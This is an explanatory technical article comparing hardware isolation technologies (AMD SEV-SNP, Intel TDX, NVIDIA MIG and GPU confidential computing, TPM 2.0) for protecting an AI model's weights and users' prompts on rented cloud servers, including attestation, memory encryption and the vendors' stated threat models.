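# Hardware isolation for AI workloads: NVIDIA MIG, AMD SEV, Intel TDX and TPM 2.0 compared

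## What needs protecting, from whom, and what each technology does

Hardware isolation uses features of processors and other chips to keep one party's code and data apart from everyone else who uses or runs the same machine. Operating systems already do some of this in software, such as stopping one program from reading another's memory. But whoever controls the operating system can remove that barrier, and on a rented server that is someone other than the renter. Chip makers have therefore moved part of the barrier into hardware.

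The four technologies compared here often appear on the same lists, but they do largely different jobs. AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) shield a rented virtual machine from the company that runs the server. NVIDIA MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) divides one graphics processor between several users. TPM 2.0 (Trusted Platform Module) is a standard for a small security component that records which software a machine booted. A fifth technology, NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC), is also relevant because AI models run mostly on GPUs, and SEV-SNP and TDX on their own protect only the central processor and its memory.

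### One model on a rented server

A company might rent an eight-GPU server from a cloud provider to serve a 70-billion-parameter language model. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, take about 140 GB at 16 bits each, or 17.5 GB per GPU if spread evenly. The company wants to keep secret both the weights, which were expensive to produce, and its users' prompts and outputs.

| Asset | At rest | In transit | In use |
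| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Files on a disk or in cloud storage | Network link to the server; PCIe, the link between processor and GPU | Processor memory during loading, then GPU memory for as long as the service runs |
| Prompts | Logs, if the company keeps any | Internet connection from the user; PCIe | Processor and GPU memory while the model answers |
| Outputs | Logs, if the company keeps any | PCIe; internet connection back to the user | Processor and GPU memory while the model answers |

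Disk encryption makes data at rest unreadable without the key, and TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, does the same for data in transit. Neither protects the weights while the model runs. A GPU computes on unencrypted numbers, so the software has to decrypt the weights first, and they then stay in memory in readable form. (Schemes for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a model of this size.) For this reason, Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing*, call protecting data in use an open problem, unlike protecting data at rest or in transit.

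The decryption key also sits in memory, at least for a while, and may be the more attractive target. Copying 140 GB off a server takes time, and somebody may notice the traffic. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, and anyone who obtains it can decrypt a stolen copy of the files.

### Five attackers

Another customer may share a GPU with the company. The company would normally keep the GPUs that hold its large model to itself, but it may also run a small filter model that needs only a fraction of a GPU, and the provider may sell the rest to someone else. That customer can run programs that look for data earlier programs left behind, or that try to infer information from how quickly the shared parts of the chip respond.

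Another customer may share the server without sharing a GPU. Cloud providers sell virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but run side by side on one physical server (the host). Host software called the hypervisor creates and schedules them. A customer would need a flaw in the hypervisor or the processor to get from their own virtual machine into someone else's.

A rogue administrator, or an outsider who has taken over the hypervisor, can access a virtual machine's data without exploiting a flaw. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), explains that in conventional virtualization the hypervisor can read and write all of a virtual machine's memory and registers. Providers respond with background checks, access audits and network segmentation, which make abuse less likely but leave the access in place.

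A person who can open the server might remove the memory modules and read them elsewhere, or fit an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket, to watch or change the traffic while the machine runs. These attacks bypass the processor, so its checks on software do not apply.

With enough queries, an attacker who has only a user account can train an imitation of the model on its answers, or get it to repeat confidential text from its instructions or training data. None of the five technologies prevents this, because the hardware is meant to decrypt the prompt, compute the answer and return it to the person who asked. The defences are in software, such as limits on the number of queries and filters on the outputs.

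### Trusting a machine from a distance

A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering the code running inside it, and it can prove what that code is. SEV-SNP and TDX turn a whole virtual machine into a TEE, called a confidential VM.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For an ordinary rented virtual machine, the TCB includes the provider's hypervisor, its management software and in effect its staff. For a confidential VM, it shrinks to the processor, the chip maker's firmware and whatever the customer loads into the VM. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one, the chip maker. In the running example, the customer loads an operating system, a GPU driver and a model server. An attacker who finds a bug in any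 of them can exploit it with a malicious request, and the encryption around the VM does not prevent this.

LWN reported that when Linux developers discussed this division of trust, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman called it "a very funny threat model" and asked how realistic it was when a hypervisor has so many other ways to interfere with a guest. Part of the answer is that AMD and Intel promise less than he seems to assume. A hypervisor can still starve a confidential VM of resources or stop it, and neither company claims otherwise. Asad and colleagues add that distrust of the hypervisor is a worst-case specification, not a judgement of any provider's intentions. This seems right, since an honest provider can still suffer a break-in.

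Physical attacks are harder to defend against. The company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the building too, so a customer who distrusts it as the hypervisor's operator still ends up trusting it with the server's physical security. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, documented in December 2025, partly address this by letting a remote party establish who physically controls a server.

The proof that a TEE offers rests on measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, a short fingerprint that changes if the input changes at all. Remote attestation is the procedure by which a distant party checks a signed statement of measurements before it trusts the machine. Christer and Rezabek, in *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*, distinguish three roles: the attester (the TEE), the relying party that wants assurance, and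 the verifier that judges the evidence. For the company with its 140 GB of encrypted weights, the exchange could run like this:

1. The company's key server picks a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the confidential VM.
2. The VM generates a fresh pair of keys and asks the platform for a report, handing over the nonce and the public key.
3. The platform binds both to the measurement of the VM's initial contents and to the version numbers of its own firmware. It signs the result with a key that a chain of certificates ties to AMD or Intel.
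4. The verifier checks the signature and certificates, compares the measurement with the value the company expects, and rejects firmware that is too old.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights key with the VM's public key and sends it over.

The nonce stops the host from passing off an old report as new. The public key ties the reply to the VM that the report describes, so the host cannot show a genuine report and then collect the weights key itself. However, as Asad and colleagues point out, a measurement identifies software but does not show how it behaves. If the company builds a backdoor into its own image by mistake, the report will still carry the correct hash of that image.

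### Why encrypting memory is not enough

SEV-SNP and TDX both encrypt data on its way from the processor chip to the memory modules and decrypt it on the way back. Inside the chip, in the caches, the data stays in plain form. The cipher is AES, in a mode that mixes in the memory address. Slightly simplified, a 16-byte block P at address a becomes

C = E(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

where E is AES encryption under a secret key, ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or, and T(a) is the "tweak", a value that depends on the address. Intel (2026), in a technical paper on its memory protections, derives the tweak by encrypting the address under a second key. Equal data at two different addresses therefore gives different ciphertext.

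The formula does not depend on time, however, so the encryption is deterministic: the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Someone who watches one address can tell when its content changes and when it returns to an earlier value. If the content has only a few possible values, the watcher can build a dictionary of them. Bertani and colleagues describe an attack, Cipherleaks, that recovered selected register values from AMD's encrypted virtual machines in this way. Using a fresh random value for every write would prevent this, but the processor would have to store that value and fetch it again on each read. AMD and Intel have instead tried to keep the ciphertext away from the hypervisor. TDX returns a fixed pattern when outside software tries to read the ciphertext, and AMD offers "ciphertext hiding" on its Zen 5 processors, according to its security bulletin *SNPeek*.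 Neither measure stops someone from reading the ciphertext with a probe on the memory bus.

Encryption of this kind provides confidentiality, but not integrity or freshness. Integrity means that the system detects altered memory, and freshness means that it detects an old copy of memory put back in place. Suppose the company turns on prompt logging while it sets up its server, and turns it off before the first customer arrives. The setting is stored in one line of encrypted memory. An attacker who flips bits in that line cannot choose the result, but without an integrity check the VM will read garbage and may act on it. An attacker who copied the line during setup can write the old ciphertext back. The VM then decrypts it normally, finds that logging is on, and starts recording its customers' prompts.

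A message authentication code (MAC), a short keyed checksum stored with each memory line, detects the flipped bits. TDX has an optional mode with a 28-bit MAC, so a random alteration passes about once in 268 million attempts, and a failed check terminates the VM. The MAC covers the ciphertext, the address tweak and a mark of ownership, so moving a valid line to another address also fails the check. An attacker can still restore an old line together with its old MAC, because every input to the MAC is the same as before.

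SEV-SNP instead has the processor block any write to a protected page by the hypervisor or another VM. In its white paper, AMD (2020) states the principle that a VM must either read the value it last wrote or get an exception. This protects both integrity and freshness against software attacks without a checksum, because software can only write to memory through the processor. An interposer on the memory bus bypasses the processor's checks, which is largely why the vendors' claims are much weaker against an attacker who can open the server.

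### What each technology claims

MIG splits one NVIDIA GPU into up to seven instances, each with its own compute units, cache slices and share of the memory. NVIDIA offers it so that several users can share one GPU without reading each other's data or slowing each other down. MIG does not encrypt memory in use or protect against the host, which sets up the partitions.

AMD says SEV-SNP keeps a virtual machine's memory and registers secret from the host and stops the host from silently changing them, using per-VM encryption and a table of memory-page owners. AMD trusts its own chip, the security processor on it, and the VM itself. It treats the hypervisor, the host's BIOS, device drivers, other VMs and plugged-in devices as malicious and possibly working together. Its earlier SEV and SEV-ES allowed for a hypervisor with bugs but not a hostile one. AMD excludes denial of service by the hypervisor,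 most side channels (leaks through timing and similar effects) and tampering with the memory bus of a running machine. It applied that last exclusion in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, where it acknowledged an attack by researchers with access to the motherboard and said it planned no mitigation. AMD may be narrowing these exclusions, since it lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the features of its EPYC 9006 processors.

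TDX is meant to give much the same protection to VMs that Intel calls trust domains, with an Intel-signed software module between the VM and the hypervisor. Intel's white paper on TDX places the firmware and the host's software, devices and operators outside the TCB. A later edition lists the adversaries, including a software attacker, who may be an administrator, and a hardware attacker, such as a technician who hooks into the memory bus. Intel claims only a limited defence against the hardware attacker. Reading memory modules offline should fail, and the optional MAC catches some tampering, but Intel says TDX does not stop replay through physical access.

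A TPM 2.0 is a separate chip or a firmware function that stores measurements of each piece of software as the machine boots. It can sign those measurements for a remote party and can release a secret only when they match expected values. It does not encrypt memory in use. If the provider boots the approved software and an administrator then uses legitimate privileges to read the memory, the TPM's measurements still match the expected values.

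GPU-CC extends a confidential VM to the GPU. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), it requires a processor with TDX or SEV, and SEV-SNP is recommended. With GPU-CC on, the hypervisor can no longer read GPU memory, and data crosses unprotected shared memory only in encrypted form. NVIDIA has written that a TEE blocks "anyone with physical access to the servers", which is broader than anything AMD or Intel claims. AMD's and Intel's narrower claims should take precedence, because the prompts and the weights key also pass through the processor's memory.

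The table shows which of the five attackers each technology is meant to stop. "Yes" means the vendor claims this protection, and attacks have since succeeded against several of these protections.

| Attacker | MIG | SEV-SNP | TDX | GPU-CC (with SEV-SNP or TDX) | TPM 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant on the same GPU | Yes, by partitioning | No, covers only the processor side | No, covers only the processor side | Pass-through modes give whole GPUs to one VM | No |
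| Tenant on the same server | Only on the GPU | Yes, except most side channels | Yes, except most side channels | Yes | No |
| Rogue administrator or compromised hypervisor | No | Yes, except most side channels and denial of service | Yes, except most side channels and denial of service | Yes, except denial of service | Reveals changed boot software; does not block access to memory |
| Person who can open the server | No | Offline reading of memory: yes. Live tampering on the memory bus: no | Offline reading: yes. Live tampering: partly. Replay: no | NVIDIA claims it; the processor's limits still apply | No protection for memory |
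| User who queries the model | No | No | No | No | No |

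## AMD SEV-SNP: encrypted virtual machines with a table of page owners

SEV-SNP is the third version of a design AMD announced in 2016. Each earlier version left the hypervisor some way to interfere, and most of SEV-SNP's parts are easier to understand if you know what those gaps were.

### From SEV to SEV-SNP

The original SEV encrypts the memory of each virtual machine, or guest, with its own AES key, so a hypervisor that reads that memory gets only ciphertext. But whenever the guest needs a device or a timer goes off, the processor stops the guest and hands control to the hypervisor. Under the original SEV, the processor saved the guest's registers to memory unencrypted when this happened, so the hypervisor could read or change them. Registers hold whatever the guest was working on, which might be part of a key.

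SEV-ES (Encrypted State), which AMD introduced in 2017, encrypts the saved registers with the guest's key, so the hypervisor can no longer read them to find out what the guest is requesting. The processor instead raises an exception called #VC inside the guest. The guest's handler copies only the values the request needs into an unencrypted page, then hands control to the hypervisor.

SEV-ES did not protect memory integrity. Asad and colleagues list four things a hypervisor could still do: overwrite a guest's page with junk, replace it with an old copy, map two guest addresses to the same physical page, or change which physical page a guest address maps to. Researchers built working attacks on these gaps, including SEVered, which remapped a running guest's pages. SEV-SNP is meant to close all four gaps against software-based attacks. It was introduced in 2021 with the EPYC 7003 (Milan) server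 processors.

### Keys and private pages

The AMD Secure Processor, a small ARM core on the same silicon as the main processor, generates the guest's key with a hardware random number generator. It then loads the key into the memory controller over a path that software on the main cores cannot reach. The Secure Processor runs its own firmware and starts before the main cores. The hypervisor still decides when the guest runs and how much memory it gets, but it must send the Secure Processor a command for any operation that involves keys.

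Each running guest has an address space identifier (ASID), a number that accompanies each of its memory accesses. The memory controller uses the ASID to pick the encryption key, so the number of key slots limits how many confidential VMs can be active at once. AMD lists 15 keys for its first EPYC generation, 509 for the second and 1,006 for the EPYC 9004. Milan encrypts with 128-bit AES in XEX mode, and the EPYC 9004 can use 256-bit AES in XTS, a standardised version of XEX. A customer can require the 256-bit mode.

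The processor's caches hold unencrypted data, and guests with the same address space identifier (ASID) share cache lines. Without a flush, a new guest that reuses an ASID might find the previous guest's data in the cache. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the firmware will not activate a guest until the hypervisor has flushed the caches and write buffers.

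A guest also needs some memory that others can read. It marks each page as private or shared with one bit in its own page tables, and ordinary network cards and disks can use only the shared pages. Software has to encrypt anything sensitive that passes through them. In the running example, the 140 GB of weights would arrive through shared pages as an encrypted file, and the VM would decrypt them in private memory. (EPYC 9005 processors can also admit an approved device to private memory, if the device supports this.)

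### The Reverse Map Table

A program's memory accesses in a virtual machine go through two address translations. The guest's operating system translates the program's address into a guest physical address, which the guest treats as a real location in memory. The hypervisor's tables then translate that into a system physical address, where the data is stored. The hypervisor needs to control this second step to divide memory between guests, but this also lets it remap a guest's pages.

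SEV-SNP adds the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which the processor checks after both address translations. The table has one 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of memory that guests may use, or about 4 GB on a server with 1 TB. Each entry records whether the page belongs to a guest, the ASID of that guest, the guest physical address at which the page should appear, and whether the guest has accepted it. Software cannot change the table with ordinary writes and has to use special instructions or go through the Secure Processor.

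On a write, the processor works out the system physical address, looks up that page's entry and compares it with the access:

- If the hypervisor is writing, the page must belong to the hypervisor. Otherwise the processor blocks the write and raises a fault.
- If a guest is writing to private memory, the entry must show that guest's ASID, the same guest address that the translation started from, and the mark of acceptance.

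Guest reads of private memory and accesses by devices go through the same check. The processor stores the result with the cached translation, so it does not have to look up the table on every access. Hypervisor reads skip the check because AMD relies on encryption to protect against them. This is why a hypervisor could study ciphertext before AMD added ciphertext hiding.

According to AMD, the processor refuses writes that would put junk in a guest's memory. Asad and colleagues write at one point that the guest instead detects the junk because it fails the application's own integrity checks. AMD's account is better, since most programs never check their own memory.

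The hypervisor fills in the table's entries when it assigns memory, so the guest must confirm each assignment. The hypervisor first runs RMPUPDATE, an instruction that assigns the page to a guest at a particular guest address and always clears the entry's Validated bit. The guest then runs PVALIDATE, which sets the bit. Only the guest can do this, and only for its own pages. The scheme works only if the guest never validates the same guest address twice. AMD suggests that the guest either validate all its memory at boot and refuse to validate any more, or keep a record of the addresses it has validated.

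When a hypervisor needs to move a guest's page to disk, the Secure Processor encrypts the page, computes an authentication tag and keeps the tag in memory that the hypervisor cannot write. When the page returns, the Secure Processor checks its contents and makes sure it goes back to its old guest address.

### An attempted page swap

Suppose that the company's VM keeps its current settings, with prompt logging off, at guest address A. An old copy of the settings, with logging on, is still in memory at guest address B. The host wants the VM to read the old page in place of the current one. The entries look like this:

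| System page | Owner | Guest address | Validated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | The company's VM | A | Yes |
| Y | The company's VM | B | Yes |

The host edits its translation tables so that A leads to Y and B leads to X. This would work under SEV or SEV-ES because no ciphertext has moved. Page Y still decrypts correctly at its system address, so the VM would read a legible settings page with logging on.

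Under SEV-SNP, the VM's read of A leads to Y, and the processor finds guest address B in Y's entry. Because A and B do not match, the processor blocks the access.

The host can try to repair the mismatch by running RMPUPDATE on Y to change the recorded guest address from B to A. The owner and address now match, but RMPUPDATE has also cleared the Validated bit, so the VM's next read of A raises a #VC exception inside the guest. The guest kernel validated A at boot, so the exception can only mean that the host has changed the page behind A, and the kernel should stop. Copying Y's ciphertext over X fails earlier, at the write check, because the host does not own X.

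The defence depends on the guest kernel, because the hardware does not stop the kernel from validating A again in response to the exception. If the kernel did so, X and Y would both be valid pages for address A, and the host could switch between them from one read to the next.

### Privilege levels inside the guest

The table also lets a guest protect some of its memory from its own kernel. SEV-SNP defines four virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs), numbered 0 to 3, with 0 the most privileged. Each virtual processor runs at one level at a time, and every RMP entry holds read, write and execute permissions for each level. When a guest validates a page, level 0 gets full access and the other levels get none. A level can then grant less privileged levels any permissions it has itself. These levels are independent of the usual division between kernel and applications, so a kernel running at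 level 2 cannot read a page that only level 0 may read.

AMD has standardised a small program for level 0, the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM). The guest's operating system runs at a less privileged level and calls the module for operations that the hardware reserves for level 0, such as validating pages and creating virtual processors. The module can also hold secrets that a compromised kernel should not be able to read, such as the keys of a virtual TPM.

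The hypervisor still decides when each level runs, so it could return control to the operating system without running the module. The calling convention guards against this with a flag that the operating system sets before the call and the module clears when the work is done. If the flag is still set afterwards, the call did not happen, and the operating system tries again.

Interrupts raise a similar problem, because an operating system may misbehave if an interrupt arrives when its designers assumed none could. In an optional mode, the hypervisor can inject only one type of exception, a "doorbell", and code at level 0 controls what is passed on to the operating system. The hypervisor can still delay the doorbell.

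Many guests have no service module. Their kernel runs at level 0 and handles everything itself, which is simpler, but an attacker who exploits the kernel then controls all four levels. I would not expect a module to make much difference to a company serving a model, because the model server needs the decrypted weights and the prompts in ordinary guest memory, where an attacker who controls the kernel can read them with or without a module.

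### From launch to signed report

A guest starts from an unencrypted image that the hypervisor supplies, so the image must not contain secrets. The launch goes as follows:

1. The hypervisor tells the Secure Processor to begin a launch and passes on the guest's policy, a set of rules that nobody can change afterwards.
2. For each page of the image, the hypervisor asks the Secure Processor to place it in guest memory. The Secure Processor adds the page to a running hash, the launch digest.
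3. The hypervisor ends the launch. The Secure Processor fixes the digest as the guest's measurement, and the guest can run.

Asad and colleagues give the rule for the digest, which in outline is

D(n) = SHA-384( D(n−1), SHA-384(page n), guest address, page type, VMPL permissions )

Each step takes in the result of the step before, so loading the same pages at different addresses or in a different order changes the final value. To know what value to expect, the company has to be able to rebuild its image byte for byte. Even a different timestamp inside a program file would make the comparison fail.

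In a typical launch, the digest covers the guest's firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's command line and the initial register state. It does not cover anything the guest loads later from disk, which in the running example probably includes the GPU driver and the model server. The measured software therefore has to verify them itself, for instance by checking each disk block against a hash tree whose root is part of the measured image.

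One page in the image describes the processor's features, and its values come from the hypervisor. If the hypervisor understated the size of the register save area, for example, the guest might reserve too little memory and overflow it. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the measurement leaves out this page's contents, but the Secure Processor checks the values at launch.

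Another page, the secrets page, contains the keys the guest uses to exchange encrypted messages with the Secure Processor. The guest can use these messages to request an attestation report at any time, and can do so repeatedly. The hypervisor carries the messages but can only deliver or drop them. The guest includes 64 bytes of its choice in each request. In the key exchange described earlier, these would be a hash of the nonce and the VM's public key.

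The report is about 1 KB long. Its main fields are:

| Field | Contents | What the verifier should check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | The launch digest | It equals the value the customer computed |
| Report data | The guest's 64 bytes | They match the nonce and public key |
| Policy | Whether the guest allows debugging, simultaneous multithreading and a migration helper; minimum firmware interface version | Debugging is off |
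| Firmware versions | Security version numbers for the Secure Processor's software and the processor's microcode | They meet the customer's minimum |
| Platform information | Whether ciphertext hiding is on, and whether a boot-time check for aliased memory completed | The customer's requirements hold |
| VMPL | The privilege level that requested the report | It is the expected level |
| Chip identifier | A value unique to the processor | It matches the certificate |
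| Signature | An ECDSA signature on the P-384 curve | It is valid under AMD's certificates |

The rule against debugging is easy to overlook but essential, because the firmware has commands that decrypt guest memory for a debugger. The hypervisor passes the firmware the policy that controls whether debugging is allowed, and the launch digest does not cover that policy. A host could therefore launch the right image with debugging allowed, and the guest would still get a genuine report with the correct measurement. A verifier that checked only the signature and the measurement would release the weights key to a VM whose memory the host can read.

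A customer can also have part of the check done at launch by signing an identity block that contains the expected digest and policy. The Secure Processor does not complete the launch if either differs. Later reports include a hash of the customer's signing key, so a verifier can tell whether the host used the block.

### The versioned chip key

The Secure Processor signs the report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which depends on both the individual chip and its firmware versions. Earlier SEV generations used one fixed key per chip, so an attacker could install an old firmware version with a known flaw, steal the key and then forge reports for any version, which no firmware update could fix.

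Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the VCEK is meant to prevent this. Each chip has a secret root seed, and security versions run from 0 to 255. Slightly simplified, the chip computes a chain of seeds

s(255) = root seed, s(i−1) = H(s(i))

where H is a one-way hash function. Firmware at version 20 receives a key derived from s(20). It can hash s(20) to get the seed for version 19, but getting the seed for version 21 would mean running the hash backwards. The chip repeats the process for the boot loader, the firmware and the microcode. The protection is only as good as the secrecy of the root seed, and Shen and Qin extracted that seed from Milan processors using software alone.

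AMD lets the hypervisor choose a lower "reported" version, which makes new firmware sign reports with an older version's key. A provider can then install an update before its customers have fetched the matching certificates. The hypervisor can also try out an update and roll it back. The firmware will not sign at the new level until the hypervisor commits to the new version, so a host cannot collect an up-to-date report and then return to the old firmware.

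The verifier checks a signature by following a chain of certificates. In AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a root key for each processor family certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the VCEK. AMD issues the VCEK certificate on request for a given chip and set of firmware versions, and the certificate stays valid for seven years. A valid certificate can therefore cover old firmware, so the company has to set its own minimum version. It should also keep its own copy of AMD's root key, since an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a different key.

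Some cloud providers do not want customers to identify individual chips. They can use an alternative key, the VLEK, which AMD derives from a seed it keeps for each provider.

### What SEV-SNP leaves out

SEV-SNP has no cryptographic integrity or freshness protection except for the tags on pages moved to disk, so the Reverse Map Table does not stop someone from changing memory without going through the processor. The table itself is stored in ordinary memory. AMD's 2020 white paper treated attacks on the memory bus of a running machine as out of scope, partly because they require so much local access and equipment. Researchers have since built working interposers, which weakens that reason.

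AMD guarantees availability only to the host. The hypervisor can always take back control from a guest or shut it down, which a provider needs to run other customers' VMs on the same machine. Customers have to protect themselves against outages by other means, such as their contract with the provider.

A hypervisor can also watch which pages a guest accesses and when. AMD argued in the white paper that these patterns mostly reveal which program is running, and that customers care more about their data. That argument is fair for a model server, which often runs widely available software. But some programs access different memory depending on the secrets they handle, and AMD leaves it to developers to avoid this.

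Finally, the trusted computing base includes the whole guest operating system. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) puts the trusted computing base of a typical confidential VM at millions of lines of code. Much of that code takes input from the host, such as network packets, disk blocks and answers to requests, and a malicious host can send anything. Misono and colleagues attributed 39% of the published vulnerabilities related to SEV-SNP and TDX to improper validation and located 54% in the underlying firmware. A smaller guest, with fewer drivers and services, would reduce exposure to improper validation, but the customer has to trust the firmware as AMD ships it.

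## Intel TDX: encrypted virtual machines guarded by a signed module

Intel uses software for most of the work of guarding a guest, whereas AMD divides that work between a table that the processor checks and a separate security processor. Intel writes and signs this software, called the TDX module. It runs on the same cores as everything else, in a processor mode that the hypervisor can enter only by calling the module. As with SEV-SNP, the hypervisor keeps control of scheduling and memory, but it must call the module for any operation on a protected guest, or trust domain.

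TDX first appeared in the 4th-generation Xeon Scalable processors as a private preview. According to Misono and colleagues, Intel opened it to the public with the 5th generation.

### A hypervisor beside the hypervisor

TDX adds a processor mode called Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM). The module runs in the more privileged half, SEAM root mode, and trust domains run in SEAM non-root mode. This copies the ordinary split between a hypervisor and its guests. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes the module as essentially a peer hypervisor between the trust domain and the host. The host hypervisor calls the module with the SEAMCALL instruction, and the trust domain calls it with TDCALL.

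When a trust domain stops, for instance because a timer goes off, the processor hands control to the module. The module saves the guest's registers in encrypted memory and loads synthetic values in their place before returning to the hypervisor. To request a service from the hypervisor, such as sending a network packet, the guest specifies which registers to share. Like SEV-ES, TDX handles some operations by raising an exception inside the guest, called #VE in TDX, so that the guest's handler can make the request.

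The module also answers some requests without involving the hypervisor. For example, according to Misono and colleagues, it returns time-stamp counter values that the host cannot falsify. The module can also swap the performance counters whenever it enters or leaves a guest, which stops the host from watching the guest through them. On the SEV-SNP processors available in 2024, the host could still watch a guest this way. Intel can add functions like these by changing the module, but all of this code has to be correct.

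### Loading the module

The host starts each step of the loading process, and Intel's code checks what the host has done:

1. The server's BIOS reserves a range of memory for SEAM and lists the memory regions that trust domains may use. MCHECK, a program inside Intel's microcode update, verifies these settings.
2. The BIOS or the operating system launches a small loader. The processor checks its signature against a hash fused into the chip and runs it in on-chip memory.
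3. This loader places a persistent loader in the reserved range, where the host's software and devices cannot reach it.
4. The persistent loader verifies the TDX module and installs it in the same range.
5. The hypervisor initialises the module, and the processor generates a random key for the module's own data.

Intel publishes the source code of the loaders and the module. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) points out that a customer must still trust Intel to sign a program that matches the published code. For the loaders, Intel includes instructions for a reproducible build, which lets outsiders check the match. MCHECK is harder to trust, and a flaw in it could undermine every later step. Aktas and colleagues could not review its source in 2023, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) still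 describes it as undocumented and closed.

The hypervisor can also replace the module while guests are running, so a provider can patch it without shutting customers down. The old module leaves data in the reserved range for the new one, which takes over the existing trust domains. Linux developers merged documentation for this into a development branch in June 2026 (Gao 2026, *x86/virt/tdx*). Because the host may have replaced the module since a report was made, a customer who cares which module is running needs a new report.

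### A key for each trust domain

Every memory access on a TDX server carries a host key identifier (HKID), a number that selects which key the memory controller's encryption engine uses. It does the same job as the ASID on AMD's processors. In the first generation of Intel's design, the HKID takes up the top bits of the physical address, so supporting more keys reduces how much memory the processor can address. A processor with 52-bit addresses that uses 6 bits for key identifiers has 64 of them and can address 64 TB.

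The platform divides these identifiers into a shared range, whose keys the host controls, and a private range that works only in SEAM (Intel, 2025). To create a trust domain, the hypervisor picks a free private identifier, and the module makes sure that no other trust domain has it. The hypervisor then calls the module to configure a random key for that identifier on each processor package in the server, but never receives the key.

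As with AMD's ASIDs, the host must flush the caches before another trust domain can use the identifier. On many processors this flush is slow and covers every guest's data, so a host may wait until it has several identifiers to recycle and flush once for all of them.

Devices cannot use private identifiers either. Aktas and colleagues explain that the IOMMU, the unit that checks devices' memory accesses, drops such requests however the host has programmed it. (TDX 2.0 adds TDX Connect, which can admit approved devices to private memory.)

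### Two sets of page tables

A trust domain marks a page as shared or private with one bit of the guest physical address. This bit also selects the tables the processor uses to translate that address to a real memory location.

The processor translates addresses in shared pages using ordinary tables that the hypervisor controls. For private pages, it uses the Secure EPT (extended page tables), a separate set encrypted in memory with the trust domain's own key. The hypervisor provides the memory for these tables, but only the module can read or edit them.

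The module also keeps a Physical Address Metadata Table (PAMT), which records the type and owner of each physical page. It resembles AMD's Reverse Map Table, which also has 16-byte entries. AMD lets the hypervisor control the translation tables, so the processor has to check each translation against the Reverse Map Table. The TDX module instead checks the PAMT when the hypervisor requests a change, and the processor then relies on the translation tables the module built. TDX therefore depends more on the module keeping correct records.

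### Adding and removing a page

When the hypervisor gives a running trust domain more memory, three things happen:

1. The hypervisor calls the module with a physical page and the guest address where it should appear.
2. The module checks that the page is free and that nothing else occupies the guest address. It enters the page in the Secure EPT as pending, and the guest cannot use it yet.
3. The guest accepts the page. The module fills it with zeros and makes it accessible.

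Taking a page away is more complicated because processor cores keep copies of recent translations. If the module simply deleted the entry, a core might go on using the page after the host had given it to someone else. The sequence is:

1. The hypervisor asks the module to block the guest address, which stops new translations to it. The module notes the current value of a counter.
2. The hypervisor asks the module to advance the counter, then interrupts every core that is running the guest. Each core discards its old translations when it next enters the guest.
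3. The hypervisor asks for the removal. The module refuses unless the tracking in step 2 is complete.

A well-behaved hypervisor gets the guest's agreement before removing a page, but the module does not require this. The host can remove any page from the guest's memory without the guest's agreement. To move a page to a different physical location, the host can use another module function that keeps the guest address the same.

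### The page swap under TDX

As in the SEV-SNP example, page X holds the company's current settings at guest address A, and page Y holds the old copy at B. The host tries to redirect the VM's next read of A to Y.

Under SEV-SNP, the host can edit its translation tables, and the processor catches the mismatch afterwards. Under TDX, the entry for A is in the Secure EPT, which the host can write to only with a shared key. Such a write corrupts the entry without pointing it at Y, and can cause a machine-check error.

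The host can instead call the module to map Y at A. The module rejects the call because A already has a page and the PAMT lists Y as in use.

The host can get past both checks by removing X and Y from the guest, which the module permits, and then offering Y as a new page at address A. The module marks Y as pending, so the VM's next read of A fails. Depending on the trust domain's configuration, the read either raises a #VE exception in the guest or stops the guest and returns control to the host, which may have to shut the guest down. If the guest's kernel accepts the page anyway, the module first overwrites it with zeros, which erases the old settings.

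TDX is safer here than SEV-SNP, where a kernel that validates address A a second time can end up reading the old settings. A careless kernel can still cause some harm under TDX, since it may read zeros where the settings used to be. Zero might mean that logging is off in one program and that password checks are off in another. Stopping the guest avoids this risk. The trust domain's attributes record this choice and appear in its attestation report, so a customer can require this setting.

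The host has one more option, which is to bypass the module and copy Y's ciphertext over X.

### Logical and cryptographic integrity

Logical integrity, one of TDX's two modes for detecting changes like this, uses one extra bit per cache line, called the TD owner bit. The processor sets the bit when a write uses a private key and clears it when any other software writes the line. If the host copies something over page X, the guest's next read finds the bit cleared, and the guest stops. TDX also hides Y's ciphertext from outside software, so the host would struggle to obtain it.

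According to Intel's specification, the memory controllers on certain platforms also check an Access Control Table. It has one bit for every 4 KB page and blocks any access to a private page made with a shared key. On these platforms, the module overwrites a page with random data before returning it to the host, so the host does not see ciphertext of known content.

Cryptographic integrity adds the 28-bit MAC described earlier, which can catch changes that bypass the processor's access checks. Such changes can come from a device on the memory bus or from Rowhammer, in which a program accesses memory rows so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Neither mode detects replay through physical access.

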